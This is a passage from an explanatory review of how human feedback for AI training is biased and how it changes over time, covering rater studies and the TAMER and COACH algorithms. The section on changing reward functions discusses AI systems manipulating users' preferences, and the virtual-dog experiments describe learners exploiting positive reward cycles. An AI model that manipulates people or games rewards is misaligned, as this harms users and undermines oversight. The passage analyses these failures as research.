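Stress could in principle have a similar effect. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that raters under prolonged strain may come to favour answers that offer immediate emotional validation. They say they have no direct evidence from RLHF raters, and propose an audit to test the idea. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation.

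Their illustrative calculations are still useful. Suppose stress affects 20% of labels and makes raters 15 points more likely to choose the validating answer on those labels. The overall rate of validating answers then rises by three points, and collecting more labels doesn't remove this bias. Shared working conditions can also reduce the information a large workforce provides. If raters work in groups of 200 and their judgements have a correlation of 0.1 within each group, 1,000 raters provide about as much information as 48 independent ones.

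### Splitting or reordering two questions

The tweet labels came from an earlier experiment on form design. In *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023), Kern, Eckman and colleagues randomly assigned raters to five versions of the form, all with the same tweets and definitions.

| Version of the form | Hate speech | Offensive language |
|---|---|---|
| Both labels on one screen | 26.8% | 51.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 29.6% | 58.8% |
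| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 28.2% | 58.5% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all again for offensive language | 33.5% | 54.4% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all again for hate speech | 31.8% | 59.0% |

Raters used each label least when the two appeared on the same screen. They may have ticked one box, decided that was good enough and moved on, which survey researchers call satisficing. Or seeing the two categories together may have made them think too hard about the difference. In the last two versions, each label was less common when raters applied it on their second pass through the tweets, perhaps because they were getting bored.

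Kern and colleagues then fine-tuned BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each version and tested each model on labels from all five versions. The model trained on the one-screen version identified offensive language with 77.2% balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on offensive and inoffensive tweets), while the other four scored between 79.2% and 80.2%. The one-screen model's predictions also differed more from the other models' predictions than those differed from each other. For hate speech, the models' accuracy ranged from 68.1% to 70.4%.

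These differences are modest, and models trained on labels from one version of the form did no better on test labels from that version than on labels from the others. The effects on raters may not be stable across experiments. In a 2022 experiment that Kern and colleagues cite, raters labelled 46.6% of tweets as hate speech when the hate speech question came first and 39.3% when it came second. In the 2023 experiment, the equivalent change made a difference of only 1.4 percentage points.

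### Rating one answer or choosing between two

Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, compared two feedback formats on 720 pairs of AI answers from an Anthropic dataset. Their 33 raters, recruited through a graduate computer science course, scored answers one at a time from 1 to 5. At another time, the same raters chose between the two answers in each pair or said they had no preference.

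Raters agreed with each other about as much when giving scores (0.48, where 0 is chance) as when making choices (0.43), although developers often assume that choosing is easier and gives cleaner data. Only about a quarter of the items that were highly contentious in one format were also highly contentious in the other.

Raters' choices matched the preferences implied by their own scores in 60% of cases. In another 28%, one format showed a preference and the other a tie, and in the remaining 12% the two formats showed opposite preferences. Changing the format can't explain all of the mismatches, because people also contradict themselves when the format stays the same. If the 68% retest agreement from *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* applied here, the change of format would account for only about eight of the 40 percentage points of mismatch.

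*Peering Through Preferences* (Bansal, Dang and Grover, 2023) found a larger mismatch of 58% between human ratings and choices. The study counted a tie in one format and a preference in the other as a disagreement, and the mismatched pairs tended to be close in quality. Some of these disagreements aren't contradictions, because a person can rate two answers 5 out of 7 and still slightly prefer one.

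Ratings on a short scale seem to hide some preferences. In *HelpSteer2-Preference*, Wang, Bukharin and colleagues (2024) found that raters collectively favoured one answer in 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores. Chance may explain some of this, because the form had no option for a tie, and three raters with no preference who chose at random would all pick the same answer a quarter of the time.

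The choice of format can also change which model appears better. Bansal and colleagues trained one reward model on GPT-3.5's ratings and another on its choices, then used each to pick the best of several answers from the same language model. When people compared the selected answers with a reference model's, the choice-trained system improved on the original model's win rate by 11.2 points and the rating-trained system by 5.3. When people rated answers separately, the choice-trained system gained 4 points and the rating-trained system gained 5. A developer who trains and evaluates in the same format may therefore overestimate the benefit.

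### Left or right

The order of answers seems to have little effect on which one people prefer. In *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (2026), people chose the second answer almost exactly half the time when the order was random. Language models acting as judges favoured the second answer, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 picked it over 60% of the time.

Even if raters as a group choose the left and right answers equally often, some may favor the left and others the right. *PARIKSHA* (2024), an evaluation of language models in several languages, tested for this by repeating 10% of the comparisons with the two answers swapped. Human verdicts stayed the same over 90% of the time on average, so position could have had little effect in either direction.

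In some datasets, raters choose the answer in one position more often. Raters in HelpSteer2-Preference favoured the second answer in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. The researchers couldn't tell whether position or quality was responsible, but the second answer also got the higher helpfulness score more often, by a similar margin. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that raters favoured the first answer by six points, and those answers also scored better when raters saw them alone. Quality is probably the main explanation in both cases.

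### Seeing the model's answer first

In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) asked 410 people to tag quotes from community conversations with themes. In the main experiment, raters chose from 20 themes about COVID-19 and vaccination. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4. Five people tagged each quote, and a tag counted if at least three of them chose it.

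The majority chose 40% of the tags GPT-4 would have suggested when the form showed no suggestions, and between 81% and 87% when it did, depending on how it presented them. The number of quotes under one theme, basing vaccine decisions on data, rose from four to 19.

The suggestions also made GPT-4 look much better at the task, although its answers hadn't changed. Its average F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both missed and wrong tags, was 0.47 against the unaided labels and 0.79 against the labels from people who had seen its suggestions. Some of the suggestions may have helped, since it is easy to overlook one theme out of 20. Schroeder and colleagues had no expert answers to separate helpful reminders from uncritical copying. Either way, a developer can't independently test a model against labels it has influenced.

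Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) did have correct answers in *Bias in the Loop*. They asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from company reports. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the reporting rules. Everyone saw suggested figures, so the missed errors may reflect the difficulty of the task rather than anchoring.

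People who first saw three wrong suggestions treated the next seven much like people who first saw three correct ones. The effort of making a correction mattered more than the order of the suggestions. When people had to type in the right figure after rejecting a suggestion, they rejected fewer suggestions, both wrong and correct, so overall accuracy barely changed. Chatbot users may likewise let a mediocre answer stand because explaining what's wrong takes effort, so treating their silence as approval would be a mistake.

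### Comparison with self-contradiction

Order trends as large as those in the tweet data would explain very little of the roughly 25% of answers that change on retest. A tweet shown again at a random position in another batch of 50 would move by about 17 places on average. At the estimated rate, this would change its chance of being labeled offensive language by 1.5 percentage points.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026) measured how consistently two raters labelled repeated items and how their labelling changed over the job. They labelled examples of antithesis in research papers, with "annoying" as one of the labels, and saw some items again without warning. Of 80 repeated labels, the first rater changed 19 and the second changed 13. The first rater used "annoying" at a steady rate after the first fifth of the job. The second rater used it more often in the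 second of two batches, which were labelled on different days, but at a steady rate within each batch.

Whether random error or a systematic shift matters more depends on how many labels a developer averages. If half of all labels are positive, the random error in an average of five labels is about 22 percentage points, so a shift of 4.5 points hardly matters for a single item. With about 125 labels, the random error is also about 4.5 points, and with thousands it is much smaller than the shift. The layout of the form could therefore matter more than individual inconsistency when a company uses ratings to estimate how much of its model's output is offensive. The effect of model suggestions is large enough to matter even with five labels per item.

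### When the learner picks the next question

In many systems, the learner selects the questions. In active learning, for instance, a model requests labels for the items that are estimated to improve it most, so the order is not random and an early mistake can affect every later question.

Suppose the manager's assistant tries to find the right length for her summaries by repeatedly halving the range. She normally wants four sentences, and the assistant starts with eight out of a possible 16. Eight seems fine to her because she has just read three rambling reports. The assistant then tries 12, ten and nine, and she says that each is too long. Her first answer ruled out anything shorter than eight, so the assistant settles on eight. If it had shown her every length in random order, the same misjudgement would have been one odd answer among many.

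Active learning also tends to select the questions on which raters are easiest to sway, because a model is often most uncertain about answers that are close in quality. Under the Bradley–Terry model, an order effect that adds 0.2 to one answer's score raises the probability of choosing that answer by five percentage points when the two scores are otherwise equal, but by less than one percentage point when they differ by 3.

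The experiments above used lists of items that didn't change in response to the rater, so we can't use them to estimate how fast such errors build up. The feedback loop can also continue from one model to the next. If programmers accept plausible suggestions partly because rejecting them takes effort, and a company trains on what they accept, its next model will probably make more suggestions of the same kind.

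## What happens when people change their minds while giving feedback?

People often start labelling before they have decided exactly what a label means. Someone who sorts pictures into "cat" and "not cat" will eventually come across a lion, or a poster of a cat, and have to decide whether it counts. Her later labels may then contradict her earlier ones because she has thought harder. A developer who treats every contradiction as an error will throw away some of the most considered judgements in the data.

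### Refining a category while labelling

Kulesza, Amershi and colleagues (2014), in *Structured Labeling for Facilitating Concept Evolution in Machine Learning*, called this process "concept evolution" and studied it in five experiments. In one, nine machine-learning experts labelled the same 200 web pages twice, four weeks apart. Amershi (2016), in *Better Machine Learning Through Data*, reports that on average they gave 81.7% of the pages the same label both times. For six of the nine, a test of symmetry found a statistically significant change in their labels.

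The test compares how many labels changed in each direction. If an expert's definition stayed fixed and she only made slips, about as many labels should move from yes to no as from no to yes. For an expert who changed 37 yes/no labels, about the average, a split of 25 to 12 would be significant. Slips alone can't easily explain a significant result, but a general change in strictness could. The test also misses refinements that cancel out, as when someone starts counting posters and stops counting lions.

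An ordinary labelling tool has one pile for yes and one for no, which makes it hard to find earlier decisions about similar items. Structured labelling, Kulesza and colleagues' alternative, lets people create, tag, split and merge groups within each pile. Someone who is unsure about cat posters can put them in their own group, postpone the decision, and later move the whole group to the other pile. In an assisted version, the software recommends a group for each new item and shows similar items.

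In the lab study, people revised more labels and labelled more consistently with structured labelling than with the traditional tool. This suggests that many revisions brought early labels into line with a definition that people settled on later. A consistent rater can still put every cat poster in the wrong pile, but a developer who disagrees can easily fix that mistake by moving the group of posters instead of checking every label.

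Without a record like this, someone who refines their definition can look careless. *Revolt* (Chang, Amershi and Kamar, 2017) argues that when guidelines are incomplete or ambiguous, screening workers doesn't make the labels consistent and can lead developers to reject honest ones.

### Grading AI output

Developers who grade a language model's output run into the same problem. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues (2024) watched nine practitioners use EvalGen, a tool that turns a person's criteria and thumbs-up or thumbs-down grades into automatic checks. Most of them graded GPT-3.5's attempts to pick out well-known people, companies and other entities from tweets. They needed criteria to grade the outputs, but had to grade outputs to work out their criteria. Their criteria changed as they graded, which Shankar and colleagues call criteria drift.

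Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a new type of bad output, and the same five reinterpreted existing criteria. Two participants had required every extracted entity to be a proper noun, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most were. Another participant hadn't considered whether "Nike" should count when the tweet contained only the hashtag "#Nike", and said "it's hard to know until you see it".

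One participant twice marked an output as bad without believing it was, to stay consistent with earlier grades. This would have raised the participant's retest agreement. A developer who rewards raters for consistency may therefore get labels that follow a standard the raters have already abandoned.

Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria ever fully settle, because people adapt them to the outputs they see and new outputs keep arriving. Their study, in which nine people worked for up to 40 minutes, was too small and short to establish this. Some of the changes they observed seem more valuable than others. Adding a criterion after an unforeseen failure is clearly learning, but relaxing a rule from "all" to "most" could mean either that the rule was too strict or that the participants had got used to a mediocre model.

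Some later tools are designed on the assumption that criteria will change. *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), for instance, presents a scoring tool called Attune and argues that users should derive criteria from the outputs, by looking at what outputs with the same score have in common and how they differ from outputs with other scores.

*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (Zhang, Wang and Chen, 2025), another, larger study, tested whether changing standards can undo the benefit of training on feedback. In it, 63 researchers rated six AI-generated research ideas and one human-written idea. A median of 23 days later, they rated the same human-written idea again, along with six AI-generated ideas selected by an evaluator tuned to the first ratings.

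After tuning, the second set of AI ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first on a scale from 0 to 10, but the same human-written idea also scored 0.44 points higher the second time. When Zhang and colleagues subtracted each person's change on the human-written idea, the AI ideas scored 0.16 points lower than before. They concluded that the apparent gain from tuning had disappeared.

The evidence for drift is weaker than the paper's title implies. The 95% confidence interval for the rise of 0.44 runs from −0.12 to 1.01, so there may have been no general shift. The interval for the corrected change in the AI ideas runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so tuning may have helped a little. Individual ratings were unstable, with a retest reliability of 0.59 (where 1 is perfect). Because the correction relies on only one repeated idea, it also adds the noise in that idea's ratings to the comparison. The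 weights researchers gave to criteria such as originality and clarity did not change significantly. Still, without the repeated idea, the team could easily have credited the tuning with an improvement.

### Changed answers and changed rules

The most detailed evidence comes from moral choices. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) asked members of the public which of two hypothetical patients should get the only available kidney. Eight features described each patient, including years on the waiting list, number of dependents, expected years of life gained and past violent crimes. People could take part in up to five sessions of 60 comparisons each, about two days apart. Six of the comparisons appeared twice in every session, with the patients and features in a new order each time.

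Keswani and colleagues measured how often people departed from their own most common answer to each repeated comparison. On average, people did so about 6% to 20% of the time, depending on the comparison. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and one favoured the other, and less consistent when the features were evenly split.

These figures measure how often someone departs from her most common answer, so they aren't directly comparable with the roughly 25% of answers that changed between two showings in the retest experiments described earlier. If someone departs from her most common answer 20% of the time, any two of her answers will differ about 32% of the time. At 6%, they will differ about 11% of the time. Even a person who tossed a coin would depart from her most common answer only about 34% of the time over six showings, because which answer is most common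 is known only after all six.

Keswani and colleagues also wanted to know whether people had changed the rule behind their answers. They fitted a simple statistical model to each person's 60 answers in a session, then had the models from two sessions predict choices for 10,000 random pairs of patients:

model stability = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

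A person can be unstable on one measure and stable on the other. Someone who always weighs the features the same way may still waver between two patients who are nearly tied. Someone who starts to care more about dependents may keep giving the same answers to the six repeated comparisons if none of them is close enough for the new weight to matter.

The researchers divided people at the median of each measure and looked for different mechanisms of change in the four groups.

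| Answers | Rule | People | Proposed mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | Stable | 147 | They relied more and more on the feature they cared about most. |
| Stable | Unstable | 49 | They simplified in the same way, from a more complex starting point. |
| Unstable | Stable | 55 | They weighed many features throughout, with little change in the rule. |
| Unstable | Unstable | 153 | They changed the weights a lot between sessions, or answered more randomly. |

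The last row doesn't separate changes of mind from noise. Sixty noisy answers give only a rough estimate of eight weights, so a person with a fixed rule would appear to change it from one session to the next. The researchers also measure how far the weights moved with a running total, which can only go up. The Bradley–Terry model predicts that even someone whose preferences never change will waver more on comparisons they find difficult, so the researchers' finding that people did this doesn't show, as they argue, that unstable answers are more than random noise.

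The timing of the sessions is better evidence of real change. Agreement between two session models fell slightly as the time between the sessions grew (a correlation of −0.12). Errors in estimating the weights should be as large for sessions two days apart as for sessions eight days apart, so they can't explain the decline. But the correlation is small, which suggests that people's rules changed only slightly or that only some people changed theirs.

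Keswani and colleagues then trained AI models to predict people's choices. Neural networks trained separately for each person with the Bradley–Terry formula had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for people whose answers and rules were both unstable than for people who were stable on both. The gap was five points for a version of GPT-2 trained on everyone's answers together, but that model made more errors than the individual networks for every group.

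A model can have a higher error rate for someone even if it has learned her preferences correctly. If she departs from her usual answer 20% of the time, even a perfectly accurate model of her preferences will mispredict 20% of her choices. A rising error rate is more informative, because steady noise would keep the rate flat. For the group that was unstable on both measures, the error rate rose significantly with the number of questions since training in three of four tests, by a few percentage points at most.

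Heavy dropout makes all of these results less certain. Of the 1,410 people who took part, 1,227 passed the attention checks, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 completed all five. The analysis covers the 404, who may have been more patient or more interested in the decisions than those who left. Dropout may also have affected the grouping. As published, the measure of a rule's stability adds up the agreement between successive sessions, so a person could look unstable just because they missed sessions, unless the researchers adjusted for it.

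### Telling learning from noise

Suppose a rater has to mark whether a chatbot's answers give medical advice.

| Order | What the answer does | Label |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Tells the user to take ibuprofen | Yes |
| 2 | Lists the symptoms of flu | Yes |
| 3 | Explains what antibiotics do | Yes |
| 4 | Gives a recipe for soup | No |
| 5 | Tells the user to stop taking a medicine | Yes |
| 6 | Lists the symptoms of measles | No |
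| 7 | Explains how vaccines work | No |

She may have counted anything about medicine at first, then noticed at the fifth answer the difference between informing people and telling them what to do. If so, the second and third labels are out of date and should change to no.

Or she may have no view on answers that only inform, and have guessed the labels for all four. Guessing would produce this exact sequence one time in 16, so among 160 such raters, about ten would appear to have had the same insight. If she was guessing, changing the second and third labels would replace two guesses with two others.

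A developer could show her the flu and measles answers side by side and ask whether they should have the same label, and if so, which one. If she has narrowed her definition, she should choose "no" for both. But she might also do that if she had guessed and wanted to seem consistent. Her explanation wouldn't be enough to tell which had happened, because people in Wu's choice-blindness experiment readily justified choices they had never made.

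For a harder test, the developer could ask her to label five new answers that only inform, mixed with some that recommend a treatment. If she has learned a narrower definition, she should say no to all five and still say yes to the recommendations. Someone guessing at random would say no to all five only one time in 32. If she starts saying no to the recommendations too, she has probably become stricter or tired.

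A developer who knows the new definition can keep most of the old labels. Lamaakal (2026), in *Provenance Guided Incremental Learning Under Evolving Concept Definitions*, gives the example of a fraud rule that first flags transactions above 5,000 and later flags those above 3,000. Only transactions between the two thresholds need new labels. In Lamaakal's tests, a system that compared the old and new rules reached 92.3% accuracy while reprocessing 14.7% of its stored records. Those rules were written down, but a rater may not be able to state her own rules precisely.

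### Which judgement should count?

When someone has truly changed her mind, a system still has to follow one of her judgements. It could use the earlier one, the later one, or the one she would endorse on reflection. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) compares eight possible rules and finds that each either encourages an AI system to influence people in undesirable ways or makes it too cautious to be useful.

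One way to model changes of mind is to write a person's reward function as R_θ, where θ is their current state of mind, including their preferences, beliefs and emotions. Standard methods maximise the sum of R_θ over time as if θ never changed. If θ can change, the designer has to choose which state of mind to use when evaluating each step, and the AI system's own actions may affect which states occur.

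Following the earlier judgement can hold people to views they would later question or improve, though it seems safe because the system would appear to gain nothing by changing the person. In one example, a therapy chatbot learns what Charlie wants while he endorses unhealthy patterns of thought, and it keeps encouraging them even though he would have come to question them later. The same rule would also hold someone to a definition of "medical advice" that she had since improved.

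Following the later judgement rewards the system for making people's judgements easier to satisfy. In another example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but would want them if he became a believer. He rates his first exposure −100, because he hasn't changed yet, and each later one +100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total is zero after two exposures and positive from the third. If only Bob's final judgement counts, even a single exposure gets a positive score, because he evaluates it as a believer. Carroll and colleagues suggest that standard RLHF resembles this last rule, because raters judge an output after reading it, when it may already have influenced them.

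Suppose Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food, but then tells it to ignore that instruction and help her order fast food. Refusing would override what she wants now, while complying would break the commitment she asked it to enforce. If the assistant has also learned that soothing her worries about health satisfies her more than encouraging good habits, she may end up sincerely content with an outcome that would have horrified her at the start.

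Using the judgement that a person would endorse on reflection avoids some of these results, but somebody has to decide which judgement that is. Carroll and colleagues point out that the formal description of Bob's case can't settle this. The same numbers could describe a reluctant student who came to value a subject after studying it, and in that case the influence might seem desirable. People who construct preferences as they answer might also reach different conclusions on different occasions, however carefully they reflect.

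Even when a system chooses the right judgement to follow, the outcome can be bad. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, a man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, whether or not it makes him happy, but he would hate the life once he had it. A system that serves this ambition pushes him into poetry and keeps him there, even though each step scores −10 by his new standards.

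The more cautious rules also have drawbacks. A system that considers only the next step might choose clickbait, which pleases users now but erodes their trust later. A system that follows the preferences a person would have developed without AI can't aim to help her improve on them. Carroll and colleagues also propose acting only when the person would rate the result at least as highly as doing nothing, from every state of mind she could reach. In Bob's case, the system could then only do nothing.

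These simplified examples show that each rule can fail, but not that it often does. With ordinary labels, a rater's later judgement is usually the better guide if she has learned something about the category and the model didn't persuade her to change her mind. Training methods that give less weight to older labels also rely on later judgements being better, so they do harm if the later labels come from tired raters.

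The kidney choices are a harder case. Many people came to rely more on a single feature, and Keswani and colleagues suggest that they may have worked out what mattered most to them or may have been saving effort. The later choices should count in the first case, and the earlier ones in the second. Stable answers don't show which rule people would endorse, either. Among those who finished all five sessions, the people with the most stable answers based their choices on few features but said that more features mattered. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone reveal too little about why someone changed, and recommend also asking people for their reasons.

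## Why does feedback change as the learner improves?

Feedback often depends on how well the learner has been doing, so a person can react differently to the same behaviour without having refined or changed her goal. When the manager's assistant first writes a three-sentence summary after weeks of rambling ones, she may call the summary excellent. Two months later she takes short summaries for granted and says nothing. A system that treats her reactions as a fixed measure of quality would infer that short summaries have got worse.

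In this section's experiments, people trained virtual dogs, virtual children and simple robots with rewards and punishments. This let researchers control what the learner did, but it is unclear how far the results apply to language models.

### Praise for what comes next

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, asked 18 people to teach a simulated robot called Sophie to bake a cake. Sophie learned by Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the long-term reward of each action in each situation. Participants used a mouse to send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment, and could attach it to a particular object, such as the flour or the bowl. They could not tell Sophie what to do. All but one succeeded in teaching the task.

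The instructions described the rewards as feedback, but many people used them as hints. Fifteen of the 18 rewarded the bowl or tray while it sat empty on the shelf in front of Sophie, presumably meaning "pick this up". Q-learning credits the reward to whatever Sophie has just done, so a reward meant as a hint may reinforce an irrelevant action.

People also gave more praise than punishment. On average, 69.8% of a participant's rewards were positive. Most participants already favored praise in the first quarter of training, before Sophie was doing much right, so good performance can't explain the imbalance. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they gave up on punishment because she didn't visibly react to it.

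Participants changed their feedback as they worked out how Sophie learned. The researchers had expected feedback to decline as the novelty wore off, but the number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training. In interviews, people said they had realised that their feedback was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. Many also stopped attaching rewards to objects because they had correctly noticed that it made no difference. What people believe about the learner therefore seems to affect the feedback they give.

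One remedy is to give people a separate way to send each kind of message. In a companion paper with the same main title, Thomaz and Breazeal (2006) modified the simulated robot to accept guidance and found significant improvements on several measures of learning in a second user study. In *Learning From Feedback on Actions Past and Intended*, Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2012) built a prototype robot that announces its next action and gave the trainer extra buttons for judging that action, so the trainer can object before the robot takes it. They hadn't yet compared the prototype with ordinary training.

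### Reward as reinforcement or as communication

Praise can work as reinforcement, something pleasant like a biscuit that the learner will try to get more of, or as communication, a message that the last step was right. The difference doesn't matter when the learner has only one choice to make, but it can matter a lot over a sequence of steps.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, tested whether people use feedback to communicate or to reinforce. A virtual dog started in the bottom-left corner of a nine-tile grid and had to reach a house in the top-right corner. It had to go up twice, then right twice, to avoid the four garden tiles at the bottom right. People scored each move from −1 (a mild electric shock) to 1 (treats), with "Good dog!" at 0.5.

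Suppose a trainer gives 0.5 for every correct move, including moves out of the garden, and −0.5 for every wrong one. A learner that reads the scores as messages can work out the route, but one that maximises its total can score more by going up twice and right, then down twice through the garden and left to the start. This loop earns four scores of 0.5 and two of −0.5, for a net gain of one point. In a ten-step day, one loop followed by the proper route earns three points, while going straight to the house earns two. With no limit on steps, the learner can keep repeating the loop and never reach the house.

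Computer scientists call this a positive reward cycle. A trainer who thought of praise as reinforcement would avoid such cycles by rewarding only arrival at the house or by punishing wrong turns more heavily. In the first experiment, 39 people scored every possible single move, and 36 of them created at least one positive reward cycle. Few participants can have thought the scoldings cancelled out the praise, because 35 of the 39 said a dog would prefer two scoldings followed by four praises to getting nothing.

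Ho and colleagues found one group of 15 people who mostly rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, and another group of 16 who tended to reward any step along the path, even backwards, so a dog could earn praise by pacing up and down. In an earlier analysis of the same data, *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (2015), Ho, Littman and colleagues identified only one person whose scores fitted the reinforcement account.

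Three later experiments, with 180 people each, tested whether trainers would adapt to a learner that exploited them. Some participants trained a learner that maximised its total score. Others trained one that used the scores to infer the intended route by Bayes' rule:

P(π\* | scores) ∝ P(π\*) × ∏ P(score | position, move, π\*)

Here π\* is a possible target policy, a rule that gives the right move from each tile, and ∏ multiplies the probabilities of all the scores so far. In one version, the learner started by treating 2,592 possible policies as equally likely, then shifted probability towards those that best explained the scores.

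People taught both kinds of learner to stay on the path, but they were much more successful at getting the inferring learners to the house. The reward-maximising learners tended to exploit the praise given along the way, yet trainers didn't cut that praise any more for them than for the other learners. Simulated trainers who rewarded only the arrival and punished wrong moves eventually taught every type of learner, so a workable scoring scheme did exist.

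This is strong evidence that people don't naturally design incentives. It is weaker evidence that they deliberately kept communicating when it wasn't working, because some may not have understood why the dog was going round in circles.

### The same step, judged differently

In two other experiments by Ho and colleagues, the dog followed a script and improved regardless of what people did. Participants gave less praise for correct steps as it got better. In the longer experiment, after seven days of perfect walks, they still gave its early steps about 0.4 points, slightly less than a "Good dog!". By then, the six-step loop that had earned an average of 1.20 points in the first experiment earned 0.19, statistically indistinguishable from zero. Fading praise can therefore remove the net reward from a loop even if the trainer never noticed the loop.

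Praise might also fade because trainers get tired. *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) describes an experiment whose results tiredness can't easily explain. Participants watched a virtual dog walk to a goal three times. The third walk always followed the same safe but indirect route. The first two were bad, mediocre or good, depending on the group, and participants were told in advance which kind of dog they had.

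MacGlashan and colleagues argue that people's feedback resembles the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the learner's current behaviour. If so, someone training a dog would praise a mediocre action if the dog usually does worse, and criticise the same action if it usually does better.

| First two walks | Advantage of the mediocre step | Average feedback (−50 to 50) |
|---|---|---|
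| Bad, straight through the forbidden tiles | Positive | +9.8 |
| Mediocre, the same safe detour | About zero | −18.3 |
| Good, the shortest safe route | Negative | −10.8 |

The feedback changed sign, so no fixed score for the step could fit all three groups. The middle row fits the advantage less well, because a dog that repeats its usual mediocre step is doing no worse than before, yet it received the harshest average score. The difference between the last two groups wasn't significant, however. Perhaps people punish a failure to improve as well as a decline.

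A contrast effect could also produce much of this pattern, because a mediocre walk looks better after two terrible ones. A developer should correct for a contrast effect but learn from a teaching strategy. An experiment could separate the two by showing people two bad walks by one dog and then a mediocre walk by another. A contrast effect should still raise the rating of the mediocre walk, whereas a trainer who is rewarding improvement has no reason to praise one dog for doing better than another.

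### Two ways to learn from fading praise

TAMER and COACH are two methods for learning from a trainer's live feedback, and they interpret fading praise differently. TAMER, which Knox and Stone introduced in 2008, builds a model of the trainer's scores and then picks the action with the highest predicted score. It doesn't add up future rewards, because it assumes the trainer has already taken the long-term effects into account. Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, set out the original update, which in simplified notation is:

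w ← w + α (h − w·φ) φ

Here φ is a list of numbers describing what the action changed, w is the list of weights the model learns, w·φ is the predicted score, h is the score the trainer actually gave, and α sets the size of the update. If the trainer gives a lower score than the model predicted, the update lowers the prediction.

COACH, from MacGlashan and colleagues, has no model of the scores. It uses each one to change the learner's policy directly:

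θ ← θ + α f ∇ log π(a|s)

π(a|s) is the probability that the learner takes action a in situation s, θ stands for the numbers that determine this probability, and f is the trainer's feedback. The gradient, ∇ log π(a|s), is the direction of change in θ that makes the action more likely. Any praise therefore strengthens the action, however faint it is, and silence changes nothing. The version for live training also allows for the trainer's reaction time and spreads feedback over recent actions.

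The formula comes from a family of reinforcement-learning methods that use an estimate of the advantage in place of f:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

The advantage of an action is Q minus V, where Q is the total future reward the learner can expect if it takes that action now and then carries on as usual, and V is what it can expect if it just carries on as usual. If the trainer's feedback equals the advantage on average, COACH converges to a local optimum, a policy that no small change would improve.

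Suppose a good action is worth 1, a bad action is worth 0, and nothing happens afterwards. If the learner chooses well 20% of the time, its usual behaviour is worth 0.2 on average, so the advantage of the good action is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8.

| How often the learner chooses well | Feedback on the good action | Feedback on the bad action | Average feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | +0.8 | −0.2 | 0 |
| 50% | +0.5 | −0.5 | 0 |
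| 90% | +0.1 | −0.9 | 0 |

The trainer's goal is the same in every row. As the learner improves, praise for the good action fades because that action is no longer much of an improvement, and criticism of the bad action gets harsher because it is now a bigger lapse. The average feedback stays at zero however good the learner gets.

Suppose there is also a third action worth 0.5, which the learner rarely tries. Early on, this mediocre action earns a score of 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3. Suppose TAMER has learned to predict 0.8 for the good action and 0.3 for the mediocre one, and each update moves a prediction halfway to the latest score. If the trainer then gives the good action 0.1 twice, its prediction falls to 0.45 and then 0.275. That is below 0.3, so TAMER switches to the mediocre action, even though the trainer's feedback on the good one was still positive. The trainer will probably give the mediocre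 action about 0.5 − 0.9 = −0.4, which sends TAMER back to the good action, but she has had to teach it the same preference again.

COACH doesn't have this problem. If a single number sets the log-odds of choosing the good action over the bad one, praise of 0.8 at the 20% stage raises that number by 0.64α, and praise of 0.1 at the 90% stage raises it by only 0.01α, which is still in the right direction.

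COACH can also tolerate some moodiness in the trainer. If she scores everything 0.3 lower on a bad day, the average update doesn't change, because the effects on the two actions cancel. They cancel only if she scores bad actions as reliably as good ones.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed a similar failure of TAMER on a real wheeled robot. They taught the robot to stay still when it saw a ball, using a burst of rewards that added up to a large score, and to drive forward when it saw only a cylinder. With both in view, the robot stayed still. When they rewarded it once for staying, it drove forward, because that one reward had lowered the predicted score for staying.

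In the same demonstration, COACH learned five behaviours in under two minutes each, while TAMER learned only the three simpler ones. One of the paper's authors did the training and deliberately used fading praise, so the comparison probably favoured COACH. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019) later adapted COACH to neural networks and trained agents to complete tasks in Minecraft with 10 to 15 minutes of live feedback.

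### When feedback isn't an advantage

COACH's guarantee depends on what trainers mean by their scores. Shah and colleagues examined two other possibilities, in which trainers either score the immediate result of each step or give 1 to a step that matches what they had in mind and 0 to any other. They found that COACH can settle on a worse policy in both cases because it ignores discounting, the convention that a reward counts for less the later it arrives.

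In their example, going left brings 4 points now and 10 a step later, while going right brings 10 points now and nothing later. If a delay of one step multiplies a reward by γ, going left is worth 4 + 10γ, which is more than 10 only when γ is above 0.6. COACH acts as if γ were 1, so it goes left even when the trainer would rather have the 10 points now.

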